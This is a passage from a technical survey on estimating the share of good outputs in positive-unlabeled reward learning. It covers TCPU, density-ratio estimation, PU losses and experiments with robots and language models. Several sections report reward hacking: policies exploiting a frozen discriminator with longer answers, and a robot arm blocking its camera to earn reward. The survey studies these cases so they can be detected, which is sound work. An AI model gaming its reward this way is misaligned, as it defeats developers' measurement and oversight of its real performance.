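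Changes to the features are harder to interpret because coarser features can only raise κ*. Suppose removing the formatting raises the estimate from 0.35 to 0.60. The formatting may have kept the estimator from recognising good outputs, or it may have helped it recognise some bad ones. Rerunning the all-good and all-bad tests with both sets of features distinguishes the two cases. If the all-good result rises towards 1 while the all-bad result stays near 0, the formatting was only a difference in style. If the all-bad result rises instead, the formatting was helping to identify failures, and 0.60 is the worse estimate.

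## Following the share as the policy changes

An estimate of the good share, α, applies to one policy at one checkpoint. If training works, α rises, so an early estimate soon becomes too low. A developer can repeat the whole estimate at each checkpoint or update the old one. Updating takes less new data, but it assumes that good outputs still look like the earlier good ones and bad outputs like the earlier bad ones, which is often untrue after further training.

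Xu and Denil kept the assumed share fixed and suggested a running estimate of it as future work. In their lifting task, the fraction of policy samples that the discriminator accepted as successes rose as the policy improved and settled near 0.5, the class prior they had put into the loss. This match does not make the fraction an estimate of α, because a classifier that fits a PU loss well gives the policy's samples an average probability equal to the assumed share, as long as that share is no higher than κ*.

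Another substitute is to raise the assumed share on a schedule, whether or not the outputs get better. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, trained an image generator with a PU loss and raised the assumed share smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7. On small pictures of cats, they compared this with a faster schedule and with constant values of 0.3 and 0.5. The faster schedule gave the worst average image quality. The constant 0.5 was worst at first and best at the end, with large swings in between. They used one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

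### Stored samples lag behind the policy

Many training loops keep old policy samples in a buffer. Suppose a buffer holds equal numbers of outputs from eight checkpoints, whose shares of good outputs rose from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. A perfect estimator run on the buffer returns the average, 0.45, which is well below the current policy's share of 0.8.

When the share rises steadily, the estimate from a buffer of k checkpoints lags by (k − 1)/2 checkpoints, or 3.5 in the example. A shorter buffer lags less. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies from a teacher's recordings, keeps only the latest four batches of policy samples. Keeping only the last four checkpoints in the example would give an estimate of 0.65.

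Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that a failure that is rare in the latest samples drops out of the discriminator's training even though the policy can still produce it. They therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with older, stored samples, but update the policy only on fresh ones. With two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this raised average win rates by 1 to 2 percentage points over training on fresh samples alone. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh samples also fell below chance only once, compared with six times without stored samples.

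If half of such a batch is fresh and half comes from the eight-checkpoint buffer, the share of good outputs in the batch is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.625. Here 0.8 is the share among fresh outputs and 0.45 is the share in the buffer. The 0.625 figure describes the discriminator's training data, whereas 0.8 describes the policy. A developer may need both, and should estimate the first from the mixed batch and the second from fresh outputs alone.

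The discriminator's average score can't replace either estimate, because a fixed output's score depends on the negatives. Ma and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrations take approach A 80% of the time and approach B 20%, while the current policy does the reverse. The best reward for A is then 2.77 higher than for B. If half of the negatives come from older policies that used each approach equally often, the gap falls to 2.01, although neither approach has become better or worse. *GLARE* (2026), which trains a forecasting model against a discriminator, warns that the score is not a calibrated measure of quality across policies.

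### Carrying an estimate forward

*Label shift* means that the good share changes while P₊ and P₋ stay the same. The policy makes the same kinds of mistakes as before, but less often, and its successes look the same.

Let P₀ be the distribution of the policy's outputs at an earlier checkpoint and P₁ the distribution now, with good shares α₀ and α₁. Subtracting P₊ from each mixture gives

P₀ − P₊ = (1 − α₀)(P₋ − P₊)

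P₁ − P₊ = (1 − α₁)(P₋ − P₊).

The two differences point in the same direction and differ only in length. An improving policy therefore moves in a straight line from P₋ towards P₊, and its remaining distance from P₊ is proportional to its bad share. If that distance falls to a quarter of its earlier value, the bad share does too. The calculation needs no sample of bad outputs, because P₋ cancels.

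In the competition solutions example, the probabilities of citing a theorem, proving the step and skipping it are P₊ = (0.5, 0.5, 0) for good outputs and P₋ = (0.2, 0, 0.8) for bad ones. When the good share is 0.2, the policy's outputs are distributed as (0.26, 0.10, 0.64), and when it is 0.8, as (0.44, 0.40, 0.16). Subtracting P₊ leaves (−0.24, −0.40, 0.64) and (−0.06, −0.10, 0.16). The second difference is a quarter of the first because the bad share has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2.

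#### The TCPU estimator

With real samples the two differences are never exactly parallel. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2026), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, start from an equation whose two sides both equal (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)P₋:

(1 − α₁)(P₀ − α₀P₊) = (1 − α₀)(P₁ − α₁P₊).

Their estimator, TCPU, picks the α₁ that brings the two sides as close together as possible. The solution is

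α̂₁ = 1 − (1 − α₀) × ⟨P₀ − P₊, P₁ − P₊⟩ / ‖P₀ − P₊‖².

The angle brackets denote a product of two distributions, computed with a kernel. For example, ⟨P₀, P₁⟩ is the average similarity between an output from the old checkpoint and one from the new. The denominator is the product of P₀ − P₊ with itself. The estimate uses demonstrations in place of samples from P₊ and doesn't require training a classifier.

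In the example, let two solutions have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The product is then 0.1568 and the denominator 0.6272, so their ratio is 0.25 and α̂₁ = 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.80.

An error in the starting share carries over to the later share, multiplied by (1 − α₁)/(1 − α₀), which is below 1 for a policy that is improving. If the developer believes that α₀ is 0.3 when it is really 0.2, the estimate of α₁ is 1 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.825 instead of 0.80. Working backwards is much riskier because it divides the error by the same factor. A developer who mistakes a later share of 0.8 for 0.9 will put the earlier share at 0.6 instead of 0.2.

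An ordinary estimate of κ* can supply α₀, but its bias carries over to the later checkpoint. If 20% of the distribution of bad outputs looks good (β = 0.2), κ* is 0.36 at the first checkpoint. TCPU turns this into 0.84 at the second, the same value as κ* there. Starting from an audited share of 0.20 instead gives 0.80. TCPU therefore doesn't need irreducibility when the starting share is audited, which is its main advantage for someone who can grade one checkpoint.

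#### How accurate it is

Mielniczuk and colleagues prove that, if the developer knows α₀, the error is at most

4√(M log(1/δ) / N) / ‖P₀ − P₊‖

with probability at least 1 − 3δ, for any δ up to about 0.054. N is the size of the smallest of the three samples, and M is the largest similarity an output can have with itself, which is 1 for the usual Gaussian kernel. The developer can calculate everything in the bound, but it is loose. With 2,000 outputs in each sample and 95% confidence it comes to 0.18 divided by the distance, and that distance can't exceed 1.41, so the guarantee is never tighter than ±0.13. The distance is also proportional to 1 − α₀, so an early checkpoint with many failures makes a better starting point than a late one.

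Actual errors were mostly much smaller. In tests on eleven datasets, the researchers set the shares by removing examples of one class and estimated α₀ with the kernel method KM2. This table gives the average errors for a starting share of 0.1, when only about 65 positives were labelled. The last two columns are for a density-ratio method and KM2 applied directly to the new sample.

| Images | True new share | TCPU | Density ratio | KM2 |
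|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.2 | 0.109 | 0.507 | 0.095 |
| | 0.8 | 0.058 | 0.083 | 0.695 |
| Photographs | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.334 | 0.059 |
| | 0.8 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.666 |
| Clothing | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.149 | 0.042 |
| | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.043 | 0.560 |

KM2's estimates were far too low at a share of 0.8, and a successful policy ends up at such shares. With more positives, about 180, its errors at 0.8 fell to between 0.17 and 0.54. TCPU also had failures, including an error of 0.165 on a dataset of artificial waveforms where both shares were 0.2.

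The image results overstate how well every method in the table would work in practice, because the researchers used the true class labels to choose the 30 most informative features, which a developer without labels can't do. The computation TCPU needs also grows with the square of the sample size. One run took 84 seconds with 2,000 examples and 55 minutes with 10,000, though comparing only a random subset of the pairs would reduce the time.

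#### The density-ratio method

Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, take a different route. They train a model once, on the demonstrations and the earlier checkpoint's outputs, to estimate the ratio p₊(x)/p₀(x). This training requires no value for the share. The model then ranks the outputs of any later checkpoint, and the estimate is the smallest value of

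(fraction of new outputs above a threshold) / (fraction of demonstrations above it),

ignoring thresholds that too few demonstrations pass. This is close to best bin estimation with a scorer that never changes. In the example, the lowest ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, for full proofs.

The method makes tracking easy, since each new checkpoint's outputs only have to be scored and compared with stored scores. Errors don't build up, because no estimate depends on an earlier one. But every estimate assumes irreducibility, and Nakajima and Sugiyama found that both their method and KM2 gave inaccurate shares in a simulation that violated it. They prove that the error shrinks as the model gets better at ranking good outputs above bad ones. In Mielniczuk and colleagues' tests, the method often returned a share near zero when samples were small.

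A new share also moves the cut-off for accepting outputs. If a classifier's probabilities were right at α₀, an output is now more likely good than bad when its old probability exceeds

α₀(1 − α₁) / [α₀(1 − α₁) + α₁(1 − α₀)].

When the share rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the cutoff is 0.06, so an output that once had a 6% chance of being good now has an even chance. (Mielniczuk and colleagues print the formula with the other term of the denominator in the numerator, which would give 0.94 and reject nearly everything.) On a set of photographs, the accuracy of a method without this adjustment fell from 92% at a share of 0.2 to 83% at 0.8. Nakajima and Sugiyama's method, which adjusts, stayed between 89% and 92%.

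When graders have already labelled one checkpoint's outputs, a developer can estimate the share of good outputs at later checkpoints without PU methods. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) studies this case. The shares can be recovered if the class distributions are linearly independent, which for two classes only requires that good and bad outputs have different distributions. Lecestre also proves that if a small fraction of the new data belongs to neither class, the error this adds to a maximum-likelihood estimate depends on the size of that fraction and not on what those data look like. This result is more reassuring when a few outputs are odd than when most of the policy's failures have changed.

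### When training changes the outputs themselves

Label shift is unlikely to hold during reinforcement learning, because P₋ changes as training removes the failures that the reward model detects, and P₊ changes as training reinforces some kinds of success more than others.

If the true share is 0.5 and half of the distribution of bad outputs becomes indistinguishable from good ones by their features, then κ* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. TCPU gives the same answer, because the outputs are distributed as if three quarters of them were good. The policy would appear to improve from 0.50 to 0.75 even though its true share stayed at 0.5. The estimate can also rise while the policy gets worse. If the true share falls to 0.4 and 70% of the bad distribution looks good, κ* is 0.82.

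The next table compares this change with two others. In each row, the policy starts with an audited share of 0.2, and its outputs fall into the same three kinds as before except where noted.

| Change since the audit | True share now | TCPU | κ* | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share has changed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Half of the bad distribution looks good | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0% |
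| All failures are of a new, recognisable kind | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 94% |
| 90% of good solutions cite a theorem | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 86% |

In the third row, every bad solution claims to have checked the result by computer, which neither the experts nor the old policy did. A classifier trained on the new outputs easily detects these solutions, so κ* is correct. TCPU is wrong because it measures how far the policy still is from P₊ in the direction of the *old* failures, which have disappeared.

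In the fourth row, by contrast, κ* collapses, as it did in the earlier example of a policy that mostly cites theorems, while TCPU, which averages over all kinds of output, loses only 0.07. TCPU also tolerated small shifts in Mielniczuk and colleagues' simulations, which moved the positives away from their original position. Its errors grew with larger shifts, and faster when the positives moved towards the negatives.

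The last column checks whether the change fits label shift. Under label shift, P₁ − P₊ points in the same direction as P₀ − P₊ but is shorter. The column gives the part of P₁ − P₊ that lies outside that direction, as a percentage of the length of P₁ − P₊. This leftover is never zero in real samples, so it needs a baseline. Mixing spare demonstrations into the old policy's outputs raises the share without changing either class, so the leftover for that mixture can serve as the baseline. Mielniczuk and colleagues leave a formal test for label shift to future work.

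A large leftover shows that the classes have changed, but they can also change when the leftover is small. In the second row, where failures become convincing, the two estimates agree and the leftover is zero, but both estimates are 0.25 too high, an error that only grading reveals.

#### Exploiting a scorer that doesn't change

Outputs that exploit the reward model score like good ones, so an estimator that uses those scores counts them as good. The risk is greatest with a fixed scorer, such as the frozen discriminator that Wiliński and colleagues' policy exploited with longer answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), on training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, reports the same problem with a fixed discriminator after about 300 steps. It reports no sign of the problem over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training on current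 samples.

The density-ratio method can have this problem because it trains its model only once. In the table's third row, if the old model ranks outputs that falsely claim a computer check as high as full proofs, the estimate is 1.00 instead of 0.50. Retraining the classifier at each checkpoint fixes this case because the new outputs are clearly different from the demonstrations. Retraining doesn't help with failures that the features can't separate from good outputs. For those, it is better to use features that the reward model doesn't use, just as the grader should differ from the source of the reward.

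#### Progress that the estimate hides

As a policy improves, its good outputs may also become less like the demonstrations. For example, when Damani and colleagues trained a policy on unit tests alone, it produced wholesale rewrites instead of small, human-like edits.

Suppose that 90% of human fixes are small edits, and that the same is true of the policy's good fixes at the start of training, when 0.50 of its fixes are good. Training raises that share to 0.65, but now only 30% of the good fixes are small. If no bad fix resembles a human one, κ* is 0.65 × 0.30/0.90, or 0.22. The estimate has fallen by 28 points although the true share has risen by 15, so someone who watched only the estimate might stop a successful run. As before, the remedy is to use features that leave out edit size but still separate good fixes from bad.

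### Shares that differ between questions

An average share of 0.5 can describe different policies. One policy may answer every question correctly half the time, while another always answers half of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Damani and colleagues define the pass rate separately for each prompt, but a loss that assumes a single share treats the two policies alike.

If the discriminator sees the question as well as the answer, its best score for a good answer from the first policy is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, and converting this with α = 0.5 correctly gives a probability of 1. For the second policy, on a question where every answer is good, the best score is 0.5, and converting this with the same α gives a probability of only 0.5 for an answer that is certainly good. A PU loss with an assumed share of 0.5 leads to the same mistake because it treats half of the answers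 to each question as bad.

The estimators also have trouble here. For the second policy, the demonstrations on unsolved questions look unlike anything the policy writes. A classifier that takes the question as input can detect this, so κ* is 0. Unless convincing failures inflate it, κ* can be no higher than the lowest share of good outputs in any group of questions that the classifier can distinguish. If the features don't reveal the question and good answers look alike across questions, κ* is 0.5.

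Label shift can also fail for the whole set of questions even when it holds on each one, because the questions differ. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the policy's share of good outputs goes from 0.4 to 0.9 on the easy ones and from 0 to 0.7 on the hard ones. The average rises from 0.2 to 0.8. At first, all good outputs come from easy questions, but later only 56% do. If hard questions need longer solutions, good outputs become longer on average, even though their lengths haven't changed within either group.

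A developer can deal with much of this by estimating the share within groups of similar questions and weighting each estimate by the group's number of outputs. The groups have to be large, because estimates from a few answers are noisy. Ma and colleagues draw eight answers per question, and even grading all eight leaves a standard error of 0.18 on that question's share when the true value is 0.5. The developer can group questions by subject, by source, or by how often an earlier checkpoint's answers agree with one another. Grouping by the reward model's current scores is unwise, because the groups would change as the policy learns to raise those scores.

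These differences matter less when training a policy with *TAD*'s reward, log D − log(1 − D). With an all-negative discriminator and representative demonstrations, this reward equals log q − log α, where q is the probability that the answer is good and α is the share for that question. Ma and colleagues use GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. Since log α is the same for all of them, it cancels, and in this ideal case the policy's update doesn't depend on the question's share. The share doesn't cancel with GAIL's reward, log(1 + q/α), and anyone who needs a threshold or a progress figure still needs to know it.

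### A monitoring routine

Because α depends on the questions as well as the policy, tracking it takes a fixed set of questions that training never uses. A workable routine is:

1. **Grade an early checkpoint.** Choose one with plenty of failures but enough successes to show what good outputs look like. Keep its ungraded outputs too, because TCPU needs a sample from the same policy.
2. **Sample afresh at each checkpoint.** Draw new answers to the fixed questions from the current policy, with the same sampling settings, and leave the training buffer out of it.
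3. **Run two estimates.** Retrain a classifier for κ*, run TCPU from the graded checkpoint, and calculate the leftover. Do this within each large group of questions.
4. **Grade a small random sample at intervals.** Do so more often when the reward is rising fast, since that is when exploitation is most likely to spread.

After a later audit, the developer has to decide whether to restart TCPU from it. The classes are more likely to have stayed the same since a recent starting point. But if the share at that point is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the distance in TCPU's denominator is only a quarter as long, and sampling noise affects the ratio up to four times as much. The developer then needs larger samples to keep the recent starting point usable.

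Some changes call for a new estimate or an audit straight away:

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| TCPU is far above κ*, or the leftover jumps | New kinds of failure, or good outputs that have drifted | Read outputs unlike both the demonstrations and the old samples, then grade a random sample |
| Both estimates rise but the audited share doesn't | Convincing failures | Rely on the audit and look for features that separate the graded failures from the good outputs |
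| Answers suddenly get longer, or one phrase spreads | Exploitation of the reward model | Grade a random sample before training continues |
| The discriminator scores fresh policy answers above demonstrations | A discriminator that has fallen behind the policy | Retrain it before using its scores for an estimate |
| The estimate falls while a trusted checker's pass rate rises | Good outputs that have left the demonstrators' habits | Revise the features, or take new positives from graded policy outputs |

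## Putting the estimate into the reward model's loss

GAIL's loss pushes down the score of every policy sample, while a PU loss pushes down only the scores of the bad ones. Since the bad samples aren't labelled, the PU loss subtracts the estimated contribution of the good samples from the loss over all policy samples. The assumed share of good samples, η, sets how much to subtract.

### Recovering the bad outputs' loss

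With a label on every policy output, a developer could train the reward model D to minimise

α·E₊[−log D] + (1 − α)·E₋[−log(1 − D)],

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over the policy's good and bad outputs. If the demonstrations are representative, they can supply the first average. The second needs a sample of bad outputs, which is missing. But the policy's outputs are a mixture of good and bad, so an average over all of them is α times the average over the good ones plus 1 − α times the average over the bad ones. Rearranging this gives

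(1 − α)·E₋[−log(1 − D)] = E_π[−log(1 − D)] − α·E₊[−log(1 − D)].

The bad outputs' loss is therefore the policy samples' loss minus α times the loss that demonstrations would have if they were labelled bad. Replacing α with η, and P₊ with the demonstrations, gives the *unbiased PU loss*:

L(D) = η·E_E[−log D] + E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_E[−log(1 − D)].

For a fixed D, its average over random samples equals the fully labelled loss, provided that η = α and the demonstrations are representative.

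In the example with three kinds of competition solution, half of the demonstrations and 38% of the policy's solutions cite a theorem. With η = 0.6, the loss counts 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of that 0.38 as good and the other 0.08 as bad, so the best score for these solutions is 0.30/0.38 = 0.79. Full proofs (30% of the policy's solutions) score 1 and solutions that skip the step score 0. Each score is the true probability that a solution of that kind is good, so the scores need no conversion.

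### Why flexible networks drive the loss below zero

Combining the two demonstration terms gives a shorter form:

L(D) = E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_E[log(D/(1 − D))].

The log odds in the last term have no upper limit, so raising only the demonstrations' scores always lowers the loss. Normally, good policy outputs resemble the demonstrations, so their scores rise too, which increases the first term and holds the demonstrations' scores down. A network that memorises the demonstrations can raise their scores without raising those of similar policy outputs. If it gives every demonstration 0.999 and every policy sample 0.001, the loss is −4.1 with η = 0.6, whereas the correct scores in the example give 0.20. A fully labelled loss can't be negative, so a negative value is a sign of overfitting.

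Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, put a floor under the part of the loss that stands for the bad outputs:

L(D) = η·E_E[−log D] + max{0, E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_E[−log(1 − D)]}.

The floor alone doesn't rule out memorising, because the network with scores of 0.999 and 0.001 now has a loss of about 0.001, which is still below 0.20. So for each small batch, the training procedure also checks whether the second expression in braces has fallen below −β, where β is a tolerance for noise. If it hasn't, the network takes an ordinary training step. If it has, the network takes a corrective step, scaled by a factor γ between 0 and 1, that raises the expression by lowering the demonstrations' scores and raising the policy samples' scores.

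Kiryo and colleagues illustrated the problem by training models to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the unbiased loss, a flexible network's training loss fell below zero, and its test loss ended higher than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits. The network trained with the non-negative version ended with the lowest test loss of the three. With a linear model, which is far less flexible, the two PU losses behaved identically.

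The floor makes the estimated loss slightly too high on average, because it replaces negative values with zero. Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow, as long as the classifier's true loss on bad outputs stays above zero.

### What a wrong share does to the scores

For a given kind of output, the unbiased loss is lowest at D*(x) = η·p_E(x)/p_π(x). With representative demonstrations, p_E/p_π equals q/α, where q is the probability that the output is good. So

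D*(x) = (η/α)·q, capped at 1.

All-negative labelling gives q/(q + α) instead. Suppose α is 0.6 and the policy writes four answers to a question. The table gives the answers' scores for three assumed shares, and then the rewards after subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

| Chance of being good (q) | Score, η = 0.3 | Score, η = 0.6 | Score, η = 0.9 | Standardised, η = 0.3 or 0.6 | Standardised, η = 0.9 |
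|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −1.36 | −1.53 |

Halving η halves every score, along with the group's average and standard deviation, so the standardised rewards don't change. If the algorithm subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, a low η only makes the policy's steps smaller.

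This cancellation depends on using D as the reward. With GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), an answer that is certainly good gets 2.4 times the reward of one with an even chance of being good when η is 0.3, and 3.9 times when η is 0.54. At η = 0.6, the certainly good answer's reward is infinite. A fixed threshold is also sensitive to η. When η is 0.3, no answer scores above 0.5, so a filter with that threshold would reject everything.

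#### When the assumed share is too high

With η = 0.9, every output with q above 0.67 gets the maximum score, so training does not favour a certain success over a likely one. Standardising the scores cannot restore the difference between them.

The cap takes effect when η exceeds the maximum proportion κ*, so κ* is a useful value for η even when it overstates α. In the version of the example where some bad solutions look like full proofs but contain a hidden error, α is 0.6 and κ* is 0.68. With η = 0.68, full proofs score 1.00 and citing solutions score 0.89, while the true probabilities are 0.88 and 0.79. Both scores are too high by the same factor, so their ranking is still correct.

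The non-negative loss can do worse than the capped formula suggests, because its floor applies to the total, not to each kind of output. With η = 0.9 in the original example, the estimate of bad outputs gives citing solutions a weight of −0.07 and full proofs a weight of −0.15. If both kinds score 0.99, they contribute −1.01 to the expression inside the floor. Solutions that skip the step are all bad, but they could then score as high as 0.96 before the expression rose above zero. Below that score, the loss doesn't penalise them, and the corrective step would push their scores up further.

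A single η can also be too high for some questions and not for others. For example, if η is 0.6 and the reward model sees the question, then on a hard question where only 20% of answers are good, it gives the maximum score to every answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being good.

#### When the assumed share is too low

With limited data, a low η has a drawback that the table doesn't show. After subtracting a share η of the demonstrations from the policy's samples, good outputs still make up (α − η)/(1 − η) of the effective negatives. If α is 0.8 and η is 0.6, half of what the loss treats as bad is good. That is better than the 80% under all-negative labelling, but the network can still lower its loss by learning to recognise the demonstrations' source. Even so, a moderate underestimate seems safer than an overestimate, because it preserves the ideal ranking.

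An accurate estimate of the share of good outputs doesn't make up for unrepresentative demonstrations. For the policy whose good solutions cite a theorem 90% of the time, α is 0.6 and κ* is 0.12. With η = 0.6, its citing solutions score 0.56 even though they are all correct, and its full proofs exceed the cap by a factor of five. Lowering η to 0.12 reduces the citing solutions' score to 0.11. Better features or different positives would help here, but a better η would not.

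#### Other losses and the evidence on wrong shares

Kiryo and colleagues recommend a bounded *sigmoid loss*, which charges 1 − D for an output labelled good and D for one labelled bad. With this loss, the PU formula simplifies to

2η·E_E[1 − D] + E_π[D] − η,

which is all-negative labelling with the demonstrations weighted by 2η. At η = 0.5 the weights are equal, so the PU loss is the same as the all-negative one apart from a constant. The best score is also always 0 or 1, with the boundary at q = α/(2η). At α = 0.6, nothing passes with η = 0.3, and everything with q above one third passes with η = 0.9. Errors in η move a threshold here, and standardising the rewards can't cancel them.

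General studies of PU learning agree that errors in the share matter but differ on how much. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) proves that the extra error grows at most in proportion to the error in the share, with a slope that depends on the range of the loss. Log loss is unbounded, so this result guarantees nothing unless the developer keeps scores away from 0 and 1. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning from Positive Unlabeled (PU) Data* (2024) reports that even small errors noticeably worsened both the unbiased and the clipped versions in its experiments. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) proposes replacing the floor with a different correction, which it describes as robust to moderate errors.

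Methods that use two shares can compound the errors in them. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods with each share correct, 20% too high or 20% too low. One method weights its data by the ratio of the second set's bad share to the first's. If both true good shares are 0.5 but the developer assumes 0.6 for the first set and 0.4 for the second, the assumed bad shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and the ratio becomes 1.5 instead of 1. In the tests, this method always did worst when the first good share was too high and the second too low.

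### Two robot experiments that fixed the share at one half

Work from 2019 and 2020 first applied the PU loss to reward learning, using simulated robots and small networks. This work is now useful mainly for showing how the loss behaves while a policy trains on the resulting reward.

#### Positive-unlabeled reward learning

Xu and Denil used the non-negative loss in GAIL, with log loss, a tolerance β, and the policy's replay buffer as the unlabelled sample. They tested it on making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. A policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The discriminator took camera images as input.

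Xu and Denil compared four versions: GAIL as first published, GAIL with heavy data augmentation, a PU version without the floor, and a non-negative PU version with it. All four came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, the original GAIL learned nothing, while the non-negative version learned faster than augmented GAIL and nearly matched the expert. At stacking, augmented GAIL began to overfit at about 10 million steps. The non-negative version reached a much higher peak but fell short of the expert. On both arm tasks, its performance levelled off and eventually declined, which they attribute to learning from data that constantly change.

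A test for memorisation used demonstrations that neither discriminator had trained on. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of them while still accepting all of its training demonstrations. The non-negative version accepted both sets throughout.

They then varied η on the lifting task and, once each policy had converged, scored held-out demonstrations and known failures. With a low η the discriminator tended to classify everything as a failure, and with a high η it classified everything as a success. At η = 0.5 it classified both sets correctly and produced the best policy. Both errors fit the derivation above, since a low η pushes all scores below one half and a high η removes the penalty on bad outputs.

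Xu and Denil held η fixed within each run and found that the best value depended on both the task and the number of demonstrations. The true share of good outputs in the buffer doesn't directly depend on the number of demonstrations, so tuning η probably also compensated for overfitting.

They also used the same loss with a reward model trained on states that already had reward labels. The PU classifier classifies whether a new state is similar enough to those states for the predicted reward to be reliable, and sets the reward to zero if it isn't. Without this check, the arm learned to move out of the camera's view or to block it, because the reward model gave these states high rewards. The policy trained with the check did about as well at lifting as one trained on the true reward. The best η on that task was again 0.5.

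The conference paper is a better source for implementing the method than Xu and Denil's preprint because it corrects two errors. The preprint gives the general loss correctly, but its log-loss version swaps the demonstrations and the policy samples inside the floored term. Its pseudocode also gives the same update for both outcomes of the test against −β.

#### Learning from recorded data

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trained robot policies entirely from stored recordings. Each of their four robot-arm tasks had 8,000 episodes, of which about a quarter succeeded. They used about one in sixteen of the successes, 161 to 298 per task, as demonstrations and treated all the other episodes as unlabelled. The share of successes among the unlabelled episodes was fixed because the data never changed, but they didn't estimate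 it and set η to 0.5 throughout.

About 23% of the unlabelled episodes were successes, less than half the assumed share. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the reward model scores single moments, not whole episodes. Even a demonstration has early moments in which the arm has achieved nothing, and these look the same as early moments in a failed episode.

The PU version still did better than all-negative labelling on three of the four tasks. Its average return was 214 against 173 for sliding a block and 257 against 232 for stacking, while training on the true rewards gave 312 and 300. Żołna and colleagues ran each version three times. Their loss had no floor, and to limit overfitting they randomly distorted the images and trained the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes. Neither they nor Xu and Denil compared an estimated η with a tuned or default one, so these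 experiments support the PU loss but don't show that estimating η improves it.

### Language-model rewards from partial feedback

The best evidence on language models comes from *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its positives are answers that users copied or shared, and every other answer is unlabelled. Whereas a standard PU loss would treat these positives as representative, the paper's method, ImplicitRM, trains two models together, one for the probability that an answer is good and one for the probability that the user responds. It uses both to divide the unlabelled answers into those that are probably good and those that are probably bad.

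They simulated the feedback using three datasets that already had ratings. They split the answers into good and bad at the median rating, then hid the labels of some good ones. This table gives the results for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings. R² measures how closely a reward model's scores match the true labels on test data, where 1 is a perfect match. The last three columns give the fraction of safe responses on three safety benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-7B with each reward model.

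| Reward model's loss | R² | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked answers as bad | 0.55 | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 |
| Unbiased PU | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| Non-negative PU | 0.65 | – | – | – |
| LaGAM, a newer PU method | 0.75 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.837 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.79 | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 |

The losses ranked similarly on the other two datasets, but every fit was weaker. On HelpSteer, which contains helpfulness ratings, R² was 0.12 for the loss that treats unmarked answers as bad, 0.28 for the non-negative loss and 0.31 for ImplicitRM.

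R² overstates the harm to a policy because it penalises scores that are uniformly too low. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, a model that ranked them perfectly but gave every score half its proper value would have an R² of only 0.5. Policy training would cancel that error by standardising rewards within each group of answers, so the benchmark results are more convincing than R². The gap of nearly 9 points on HarmBench is far larger than the sampling error from 2,000 test cases, though it could include some variation between training runs. A smaller Qwen3 model improved by about as much, from 0.908 to 0.982. But the judge counts every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would get a perfect score. This part of the comparison also omits the non-negative loss.

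The results are weaker evidence about uneven feedback than the method's purpose suggests. In the simulation as Wang and colleagues describe it, the chance of a mark depends only on whether the answer is good, so the marked answers are a random sample of the good ones. A PU loss that assumes the right share of good answers should work well in that case. Wang and colleagues don't report the share they used for their PU losses, and a poor value could explain part of the gap between 0.65 and 0.79.

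ImplicitRM doesn't avoid the problem of recovering the good share, either. The marks determine only the product of two probabilities, that an answer is good and that a good answer gets marked. If users mark 30% of a certain kind of answer, 30% may be good and all of those marked, or 60% may be good and half of those marked. The proof that the loss is unbiased assumes that the model has already divided the unmarked answers correctly. The average of the model's quality scores would be an estimate of the good share, but the paper doesn't test that estimate.

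The choice of loss matters most when feedback is rare. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general ratings, ImplicitRM outperformed treating unmarked answers as bad by about 0.65 in R² when 10% of good answers were marked, and by 0.10 when 90% were.

#### Distillation that never uses a share

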